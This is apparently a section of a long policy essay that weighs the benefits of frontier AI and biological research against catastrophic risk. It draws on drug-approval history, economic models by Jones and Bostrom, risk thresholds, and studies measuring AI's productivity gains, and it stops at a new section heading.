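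Studies that companies promise at approval are often late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services examined accelerated approvals, the route natalizumab had taken. Of 104 approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date. A company already selling a drug has little commercial reason to hurry to finish a trial that could end its sales. Later that year, Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval.

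### What carries over to AI and biological research?

Medicines are unusually easy to assess. Each has stated uses and identifiable users, trials provide a comparison group, doctors can count doses, and the manufacturer can stop supplying the product. Medicine safety monitoring still misses many harms and responds slowly to others, so a technology without these advantages is likely to be harder to keep under review.

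General-purpose AI lacks several of the features that help medicine keep benefit and risk under review. The same model may draft letters, give medical advice and write software, and evidence about one use is of little help in judging the others. Researchers can run a randomised trial of an AI tutor, but they have no comparison group for AI's effects on a whole society. Developers replace their models frequently, whereas a drug's active ingredient stays the same for decades. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the model the way a drug company can recall a batch of pills.

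In some ways, though, AI developers are better placed than drug companies. If a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can record how many people use it and for what, and can cut off access at once. Developers can also reserve dangerous capabilities for vetted users, as TOUCH restricts natalizumab to enrolled patients. Regulators could require periodic reports like those for medicines, in which developers assess major uses separately and explain whether earlier safeguards worked.

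In biology, vaccines and gene therapies already go through medicines regulation. Organisms released into the environment fit it poorly because they can multiply and spread to people who never chose to be exposed, and may be impossible to recall. Research on dangerous pathogens also fits poorly, because its main benefit is knowledge that may help people years later, while an accident could immediately harm people outside the laboratory. Patients in a drug trial, by contrast, have agreed to take part, and doctors watch them for side effects.

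Doctors and regulators also learn from harms that usually appear one patient at a time. Two cases of PML were enough to halt sales of natalizumab when about 7,000 people had received it. An engineered pathogen or an AI system outside human control might cause widespread harm without first causing a few isolated cases.

### Should AI have an approval agency?

Several writers have nevertheless proposed an agency for AI modelled on the FDA. Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, argued in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) that a US agency should be able to keep certain algorithms off the market until their developers had shown they were safe and effective. *Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, draws on the FDA's model to recommend approval gates and continued oversight for the large models that other AI products depend on.

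This approach is attractive mainly because AI developers would carry the burden of proof, as drug companies already do. A company that needs evidence to sell a product has a strong reason to gather it, and must share it with officials, who can ask for more.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell identify several problems with FDA-style approval for AI. An agency would find it hard to define the product it was approving, because other companies adapt a model and build it into their own services. Some possible harms are too poorly understood for anyone to give them meaningful probabilities, and some may spread from one user or system to others. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation, but they think regulators would first need better tests and more experience with other kinds of rules.

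Economists worry instead that approval delays useful products. In 1973 Sam Peltzman estimated that a 1962 US law requiring proof that new drugs work had sharply reduced the number reaching the market and cost patients more than it saved them. A similar requirement for AI could also favour large companies that can afford the tests.

These objections apply most strongly to a single decision on everything a general-purpose model might do. They apply less to approval for a defined use, such as reading medical scans, where testers can compare the model's results with those of doctors. Reviewing an AI product just before sale could also be too late, because a highly capable system might cause serious harm while its developer was still testing it or using it internally. Drug companies need clearance before they first give an experimental drug to people. The closest equivalent for AI would be a review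 before a developer trains a much more capable system or uses it internally. Reviewers would not yet have evidence from ordinary use.

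## Can everyday benefits and a chance of catastrophe be put on one scale?

Medicines regulators compare benefits and harms for the same group of patients, and both usually concern health. With frontier AI, the comparison may be between higher living standards and a small chance that everyone dies. Economists put the two on one scale by converting them into utility, a number for how good a life is for the person living it. If being dead has a utility of zero and d is the probability of extinction, the simplest rule is to accept the technology when

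(1 − d) × utility with the technology > utility without it

Suppose people now consume 1 unit a year and have a utility of 6. With the technology, their consumption, c, grows by 10% a year for 40 years, to about 55. If utility is logarithmic, 6 + ln(c), it rises from 6 to 10, and people should accept a risk of extinction of up to 4/10, or 40%. If utility is instead 6 + 1 − 1/c, it rises from 6 to only 6.98, and the highest acceptable risk is about 14%.

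The gap arises because the two formulas differ in how fast extra consumption loses value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. With the second formula, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next 0.25 and the next 0.125, so utility can never exceed 7, and even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of at most one in seven.

### Jones's models

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses utility functions like these to ask how long society should run an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. Jones, an economist at Stanford, finds that people should continue as long as

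v(c) ≤ g/δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, v is about 6, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 by the usual estimates and average consumption is about $40,000. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

With a risk of 1% a year, g/δ is 10, so people should stop when v reaches 10. If utility is logarithmic, that takes 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk is about 33%. With the second formula, it takes only 4.5 years, by which time consumption is 57% higher and the total risk is 4%. If the risk is 2% a year, g/δ is 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, so people should not start.

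Someone who used the second formula and had to accept or refuse all 40 years at once would refuse, because 33% is far above the 14% limit. Deciding in steps lets people take the most valuable part of the growth and then stop. (Jones's model is simplified so that the growth and the risk arrive at once, and the "years" measure how intensively people use the AI.)

In a second model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt the AI. Without the AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year and 1% of people would die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Jones calculates the highest acceptable risk of extinction for different values of γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. Logarithmic utility has a γ of 1, and the second formula has a γ of 2.

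| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%, half the one-in-seven limit above, because people would get much richer even without AI. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more. With 10% growth, it rises from 4.9% to 29% if AI also halves the death rate. In this model, extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, so people are trading one risk of death against another.

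Jones gets the 29% limit by assuming that AI will double life expectancy. Jones also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer before using it, and treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and for them the limits should be lower.

Houlden (2024) extended the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* so that a pause could reduce the risk. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the pause results. In the corrected version, pausing was best in some cases.

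### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks how much it would be worth spending to make it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person of about $85,000.

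In the baseline case, there is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation counts only people alive today. Adding one future generation as large as the present one raises the best spending level to 29.5% of GDP a year.

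Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the other third it was almost always zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

The weakest assumption is how much the spending would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured. In the United States, 15.8% of GDP is several trillion dollars a year, far more than today's safety researchers could use well. The case for spending more is stronger than the case for any particular amount. Jones likewise declines to name an exact figure in an article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), but says it should be far higher than current spending.

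### Bostrom's case against long delays

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts the deaths of people now living as a harm of delaying superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing.

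Suppose that people have 40 years left to live on average. If ageing stopped and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If superintelligence would achieve this but has a probability d of causing extinction, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − d) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any d below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

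Waiting may be better than either launching now or never launching, because safety research can lower the risk in the meantime. Bostrom calculates how long people should wait to maximise their expected years of life:

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk if launched now | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
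| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

A long wait makes the most sense when safety improves slowly but steadily. If safety improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting achieves little.

When the risk falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula implies launching once it reaches about 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would lose their chance of a much longer life by dying first. This calculation overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. With 0.8%, the same formula implies waiting until the risk falls to about 6%. Starting from 20%,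 that would take several years instead of eight months, even allowing for the death rate to rise as today's population ages.

The results also depend on how people value later years. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the table is to launch now. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If they also expect life after a successful launch to be twice as good, launching now is best again.

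In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself. The best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Bostrom also finds that people do better with a policy that depends on safety tests than with a fixed launch date. Such a policy is a form of continuous assessment, since they can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

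Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A badly run pause could push development into secret or military programmes, or last indefinitely. People who are old, ill or poor also have more to gain from an early launch than those who are young and comfortable.

The acceptable level of risk may also differ between individuals and humanity. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that people who cared only about their own survival should accept more.

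### Future generations

Bostrom deliberately leaves out people who are not yet born. Including them can reverse the result, as he showed in earlier work. If humanity could otherwise survive for a million years, waiting ten years would give up only 1/100,000 of that future. The wait would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than a thousandth of a percentage point, however many people died in the meantime.

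This argument can justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley conclude that democratic governments cannot base their policy on it. They add that governments do not need it, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

Giving the future more weight does not always favour caution either. In Jones's second model, with a γ of 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. Much of that increase comes from holding the birth rate constant, so that fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and lives twice as long, Jones finds an acceptable risk of 50%.

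Counting only existing people has its own difficulties. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that the paper examines one part of a more complex moral view and is not a complete guide to what to do. Another participant defended that part, arguing that most people care much more about their living relatives than about distant descendants. Both points seem right. Existing people's lives deserve considerable weight, but a calculation that gives no weight to anyone else cannot settle the question.

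### Who may accept the gamble?

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) describes a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two family members. Almost anyone would refuse. Expected value also favors refusing, because a 1% chance of losing 40 remaining years is an expected loss of nearly five months, so the example does not show that expected values mislead. The driver does ask, however, and the passenger can refuse, as a patient can refuse surgery. Most people will have no such say in whether a company launches superintelligence.

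In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent at all. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Häggström also doubts that most people want what Bostrom's model assumes they want. Few would accept a high risk of dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and many care about things that a count of healthy years leaves out.

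In the online discussion, Bostrom answered a similar objection by saying that one can study the trade-offs of an operation without deciding who should make the choice. That is reasonable, but the objection still applies to anyone who uses the results to justify a launch. Consent is also a problem for delay. Someone with a terminal illness may want to take the risk, and a majority that votes to wait harms that person. However, delaying differs somewhat from launching because people who wait can vote again later.

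### Weitzman's result

All these calculations need a probability of catastrophe. In a 2009 article on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that poorly understood worst outcomes can dominate a cost-benefit analysis. With limited data, people cannot be sure how quickly the probability of a disaster falls as its size grows. If it falls slowly enough (a "fat tail") and utility drops without limit as consumption approaches zero, the expected loss is infinite. Society would then be willing to give up almost anything today to secure a little consumption in the worst cases.

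For example, suppose that utility is −1/c, where c is consumption, and that a disaster can halve consumption any number of times. Each further halving doubles the harm. If each further halving is half as likely as the one before, every size of disaster adds the same amount to the expected loss, and the total has no limit. If each is only a quarter as likely, the total is finite. We cannot tell from the historical record which is true, because the two cases differ in the probability of disasters that have never happened.

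William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result holds only under special conditions, when there is a fat tail and the possible loss of utility is unlimited. Robert Pindyck showed that it disappears once the possible loss has a ceiling, and that the case for preventing a catastrophe can be strong even without fat tails. Weitzman answered that the outcome of the analysis then depends largely on the ceiling, and that nobody knows where to set it. In the example, the expected loss is 10 if the halvings stop at ten and 20 if they stop at twenty.

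Jones's models avoid the infinity because they treat extinction as a finite loss, equal to the utility that people would otherwise have had. Their results still depend heavily on assumptions that data cannot settle. Refusing a technology may also carry fat-tailed risks, as adopting it may. For example, refusing advanced AI could leave people less able to stop an engineered pandemic, so an extreme risk from AI does not automatically favour refusing it.

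### Where could the probabilities come from?

The easiest way to get a probability is to ask experts. Jones reports that in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the averages were above 10%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents in a 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These figures show that concern is widespread among researchers, but they are weak evidence of the actual risk, because experts in a new field have no record of similar cases to check their judgement against. Even if experts agreed on a figure, whether the risk was acceptable would depend on the benefits of AI. When γ is 2 and growth is 10%, a 10% risk is about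 twice Jones's limit if AI only makes people richer, but about a third of the limit if AI also halves the death rate.

Another approach is to break the risk into steps. Engineers have done this for nuclear reactors since the 1970s by tracing how failures of individual parts could combine into an accident. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, discusses two main proposals for AI. The first is scenario-based estimation, in which analysts describe the ways an AI system could lead to harm and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. Suppose that ten criminal groups a year attack a certain kind of company, that AI raises their success rate from 5% to 8%, and that each success costs $200 million. The AI then adds 10 × 0.03 × $200 million, or $60 million a year, in expected damage.

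The second proposal uses Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. These are useful because the steps of an attack are rarely independent. An attack with three independent stages, each with a 10% chance of success, succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts. If success at the first stage raises the chance at each later stage to 50%, the attack succeeds 25 times as often.

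Bayesian networks also let analysts update an estimate when new evidence arrives, as continuous assessment requires. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a test would detect it 80% of the time and give a false alarm 10% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it has the ability falls to 2.4%. If the test would detect the ability only 30% of the time, the probability falls only to 8%. The reliability of the update therefore depends on how well analysts know the test's error rates.

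Jackson and colleagues note that the calculations and expert estimates become harder as a network grows. Methods from nuclear safety assume that engineers can identify most of the ways a system might fail, which is not true of general-purpose AI. The researchers also ask how to check risk models and keep track of their assumptions, and who should maintain them. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act requires "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define it, and researchers do not agree on what it is.

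A model can also omit a danger completely. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the hardest problem with AI is that analysts cannot list the events they would assign probabilities to. They propose that one team regularly write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The US terrorism insurance programme set a precedent when it asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta.

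This method should work better for estimating damage than probability. Insurers already know what buildings and lost business cost, but they have no claims history for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, and using two independent teams does not provide one. The method would also help analysts notice dangers they had overlooked.

### Limits instead of balancing

Some critics think the whole exercise is a mistake. In *Emerging biotechnologies* (2012), the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, argued that risk-benefit models are not appropriate for regulating new biotechnologies, because their effects are too uncertain and people disagree about what counts as a benefit or a harm. The council did not think better-designed regulation would solve this. It called for continuous public reflection and adaptation to keep society from becoming locked into one technology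 or crowding out others.

This is a strong objection to reducing everything to a single number. The range of Jones's limits shows that experts could agree on every fact and still reach opposite conclusions because they value wealth or long life differently. The objection is weaker against broader risk-benefit assessment, in which people state their reasons and can revise them. Somebody still has to decide whether to allow a particular experiment or product, and reflection alone does not give them a rule for deciding.

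A more definite alternative is to set a limit on risk that no benefit can override. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, describe how this works in nuclear power. US operators must show that the yearly chance of serious damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 and that the yearly chance of a large release of radioactivity is below 1 in a million. They cannot exceed these limits even if doing so would make electricity cheaper. The United Kingdom relies less on numerical limits and requires operators to reduce risks until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth.

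These limits are much stricter than the ones in the economic models. Jones's lowest figure in the table is a 1.9% risk of ending humanity. A reactor at the US limit for core damage, a far less severe outcome, would take 190 years to reach the same level of risk.

Setting fixed limits still involves weighing benefits because, as Behrens and Özcan note, governments consider a technology's advantages when they decide how much risk to accept. But they do this in advance and for a whole industry, which makes it harder for a company to argue that its own product deserves an exception. However, a limit may also block a product that would save more lives than it endangered, so officials need a way to revise it openly.

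A limit on probability is also useful only if someone can estimate the probability. Nuclear engineers can test pumps and valves and calculate how often they fail together. For AI, the estimates are so uncertain that a developer could often argue that its system was within the limit. A limit on something easier to observe, such as a specific dangerous ability, would be easier to enforce, but it would work only if that ability reliably indicated the danger and tests could detect it before the harm occurred.

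## Are benefits measured as carefully as risks?

A trial has usually measured a drug's benefit by the time the FDA weighs that benefit against the drug's risks. People who assess AI rarely have comparable measurements. They tend to list possible harms in detail and cover benefits briefly, or to rely on usage figures as evidence of benefit.

### Frameworks that score both

The Responsible AI Lab at the National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights organisation, reviewed several existing impact assessments, including an international standard for managing AI, a human rights assessment from Ontario and the Canadian government's tool for assessing algorithms. Its paper *A Framework for Evaluating AI Risks and Benefits* explains that these assessments pay too little attention to measuring benefits, so it is hard to tell whether an AI system improves on the status quo. They also concentrate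 on the period before deployment, when few benefits have had time to appear.

The lab's own assessment has 60 scoreable questions in eight steps. It is for organisations that use or buy AI in fields such as housing, lending and insurance, and the scores help them judge whether the expected benefits are in proportion to the remaining risks. Judging by their titles, though, only one step, "Advancing Fairness and Consumer Opportunity", is mainly about benefits.

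The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, drew up tables of harms and benefits to help regulators decide which uses of AI matter most. Each table of harms has a matching table of benefits. Physical injury, for example, is paired with physical health, which includes better diagnosis and safer working conditions. Users score each table from 1 to 5 and choose their own weights. The first seven pairs list 34 harms and 23 benefits.

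Some of the benefit scores reward precautions. A system can get a 5 for physical health if it comes with sufficient warnings of danger, and a 5 for privacy protection if it stores data securely. Secure storage also earns a 1, the best score, in the matching table of harms, so the same precaution counts twice. Yet secure storage doesn't give patients more privacy than they would have had if their hospital had never bought the system. A regulator can also choose weights that produce the verdict they want.

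### Activity, output and welfare

A benefit score is more informative if it is based on a measurement, but a lot depends on whether that measurement is of activity (the work people do with a technology), output (the work they complete) or welfare (how much better off anyone is as a result). At each level, a gain counts only if it would not have happened without the technology.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) come close to covering all three levels in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. To estimate what would have happened without AI, they matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

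| Level | Measure | Change after adopting all the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Lines of code written | 17.3 times as many |
| Activity | Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times as many |
| Activity | Projects worked on | 1.5 times as many |
| Output | Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times as many |
| Welfare (rough guide) | Total use of new apps in their first three months | No increase |

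The last row comes from separate data on four app marketplaces, which show what happened over time but do not compare individual programmers.

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code and launch the product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's work and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. As an illustration, suppose that output Y depends equally on code written, C, and human review, H:

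Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If C and H both start at 1, so does Y. Doubling the code then raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by 2.8 raises output by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26% unless people could also review more.

Flat usage does not prove that nobody gained, because people can benefit from switching to an app that suits them better even if they spend no more time on it. But Demirer and colleagues found little sign of this, because a growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study also does not cover software that companies write for their own use, which could be valuable without appearing in an app store.

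An assessor who counted commits would conclude that AI had almost tripled programmers' productivity, while one who counted releases would put the gain at 30%. Neither figure measures how much the software is worth to its users.

### Time saved and time moved

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a one-year goal of doubling the number of code changes each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. Changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

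AI may not have caused the whole increase. When the researchers compared developers before and after they adopted AI, adjusting for company-wide trends, their main estimate was that AI increased the number of changes by 46%. Two other methods gave average increases of only about 14% and 18%. Both of these estimates were statistically uncertain, though the methods tend to understate a gain that grows with use.

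Each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check, and the share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but faults can take longer to notice. He and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not show the value of the added code.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes two ways to count saved time. On the "stopwatch view", saved time is whatever a clock records. On the "ledger view", it is the difference in time between the whole workflow with the tool and the whole workflow without it, each followed until somebody uses the result. If a developer finishes an hour sooner but a colleague needs 40 extra minutes to check the code, the saving is an hour on the stopwatch view and 20 minutes on the ledger view.

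Self-reported savings need even more caution. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may no longer apply, but the trial shows how badly people can misjudge their speed.

### Gains in science

AI's contribution to science could be one of its largest benefits, because a discovery can help people who never use AI. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models and a survey of scientists. The surveyed scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research.

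Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that the survey's 637 respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking AI's output. About 44% of all respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

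An untested hypothesis does not yet benefit anyone outside the laboratory. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu told Gamble (2026) that the study did not assess the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog. About half of the respondents also said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects. If AI has this effect, scientists could complete more projects but make fewer important discoveries.

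Scientists' widespread use of AI is weak evidence of its benefits, because they may adopt it to keep up with competitors. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools, but only 22% of American respondents expected AI to improve the quality of their work.

Laboratory tests can provide firmer evidence. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs and meant to attach to five target proteins. OpenAI's laboratory partner, Onava, tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). One target accounted for 18 of the successes and another for only one.

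The test shows that the designs can work physically, but the benefit depends on what biologists could already do. They already had specialised protein-design programs such as RFdiffusion, whose original study reported higher success rates, though these rates depend on how strictly researchers filter designs before testing and how they define success. Specialised models also helped supply sequences and choose candidates in OpenAI's own test. GPT-6 may be more useful for its flexibility, since a scientist can give it a different task by rewriting the prompt. Even a protein that attaches perfectly is a long way from a medicine, which must also work safely in patients.

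### Effects on national output

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra investment had reached 1.3% of GDP but had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because an assumed three-quarters of the spending went on imports. Adding the effect of the stock market boom, which encourages shareholders to spend more, brings the estimated gain to about 0.6%.

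These figures measure the effect of building AI and of investors' hopes for it. A data centre that nobody ever used would add as much to GDP while it was being built. Furman left out any increase in productivity from using AI and called the signs of one "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the effect on national productivity has been small so far.

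GDP can miss benefits too. Someone who gets good medical advice from a free chatbot may gain a great deal without adding anything to GDP. Low GDP figures are therefore evidence against claims that AI has already transformed the economy, but they do not show that people benefit little from AI.

### Promises made by sellers

Much of the evidence on benefits comes from companies that sell AI. Google employees led the survey of scientists, and OpenAI has studied its own customers. In *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but the study covered scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan, who probably already thought it was useful. Companies have data that nobody else can collect, so it should not be ignored, but outsiders should be able to check it.

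Promised benefits go much further than measured ones. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as expecting AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological and medical research into five to ten. This forecast may be right, but an assessor who counts it in full should also count the harms that equally capable AI could cause. Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* openly leaves out these harms. It assumes that civilisation survives, and concedes that a golden age of science could become a golden age of bioterrorism.

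Success stories can also mislead. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the microbiologist José Penadés and colleagues spent most of a decade working out how certain superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. Google's AI Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first after two days, without having seen their unpublished result. This is impressive, but the team would still have needed experiments to confirm the explanation, and one success does not show how often the system's first choice is wrong.

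Multiplying a small saving across many people can produce an enormous benefit estimate. Verdict (2025) reported that AI-powered patent searches could save British researchers 600 million hours a year, worth £11–20 billion. The calculation applied an average weekly saving to all 2.8 million people in research and development jobs and multiplied the hours by their average pay. This assumes that everyone in these jobs could save as much time as the average user and that every saved hour produces something worth an hour's pay.

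Independent academic work can be unreliable too. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a study of AI's effect on scientific discovery. MIT later announced that it had no confidence in the study's data or in the truth of the research (Quanta Magazine, *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*, 2025).

### The costs of delay

Assessors can also underestimate benefits because the people who lose from a delay are hard to identify. When Biogen suspended natalizumab in 2005, doctors knew which patients had PML, but they couldn't tell which patients relapsed because they lacked the drug, since people with MS often relapse anyway. We can still estimate how many relapses the drug would have prevented. If 7,000 patients would have averaged 0.7 relapses a year without treatment, the drug's 68% reduction would have prevented about 3,300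 a year, or fewer if patients switched to another drug.

An official who approves a harmful product may have to face the people it hurt, but one who delays a useful product rarely has to face the people it would have helped. This gives regulators a reason to be too cautious. A company that earns nothing until it launches a product has the opposite bias.

The natalizumab estimate was possible because a trial had measured the drug's effect. For a new AI system, we usually have only a forecast. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of producing a treatment that would save 10,000 lives a year. The expected loss from a six-month delay is then 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 500 lives. If the chance is really 1%, the expected loss is 50 lives. Bostrom's argument against long delays depends on a similar forecast about superintelligence.

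A delay may also do little harm if something else is holding up progress. If laboratories already have more hypotheses than they can test, getting more six months sooner may not make a treatment available any earlier.

### Who gains and who bears the risk?

An estimate of total benefits may not show who receives them. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch. Their shareholders have gained far more than most people. Many AI users benefit too, but a catastrophe could also kill people who own no shares and never use AI.

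A project usually passes a cost-benefit analysis if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay. Suppose a product is worth $200 to each of a million users and exposes a million other people to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. At $10 million per life, the benefit is $200 million and the expected harm is $100 million, so the product passes. The people at risk get nothing, and nobody can compensate the ten who are expected to die. An assessment should therefore report benefits and risks for each group as well as in total.

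A technology can also benefit individuals while harming their field as a whole. Physics World describes a finding by Evans and colleagues that scientific papers using AI cluster more tightly around particular problems than other papers do. Each scientist may benefit from working where data are plentiful, while society loses discoveries in neglected areas.

### Benefits that reduce risk

Some technologies make catastrophes less likely or less severe. Assessors can compare these benefits with the risks without weighing lives against income. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) proposes speeding up such technologies relative to dangerous ones. These beneficial technologies include safety technologies, which make another technology less hazardous, defensive technologies, which protect people from its effects, and safer substitutes, such as low-emission energy in place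 of coal.

The most important factor is how long a danger exists before there is a defence against it. Suppose a tool for making dangerous viruses will arrive in five years and a reliable defence in eight. If the risk of a catastrophe is 2% a year in between, the total risk is about 6%. Developing the defence two years sooner would cut this to 2%, and so would delaying the dangerous tool by two years. Speeding up both by two years would leave the three-year gap, and the risk, unchanged. Speeding up science in general therefore does not necessarily make people safer, even if it brings defences sooner.

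However, many technologies can be used for both good and harm. An AI system that finds flaws in software can help engineers repair them or criminals exploit them. One that designs proteins to block a disease might help someone design a toxin. Funders may be unable to predict early on which use will matter more, which is the problem Collingridge described.

This objection makes it hard to sort whole technologies into good and bad, but people can still favour protective uses. Developers can give defenders access first, and governments can pay for things that attackers have little use for, such as vaccine factories or staff to install security updates. A head start helps defenders because a hospital has to update every computer to keep out a criminal who may need only one that was missed.

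Almost any developer can point to some protective use, so assessors need to measure this benefit as much as any other. For the flaw-finding system, they could count the serious flaws engineers repaired before anyone exploited them, subtract those the engineers would have found without AI, and compare the result with the attacks the system made possible.

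## What happened when hazardous biological research was weighed this way?

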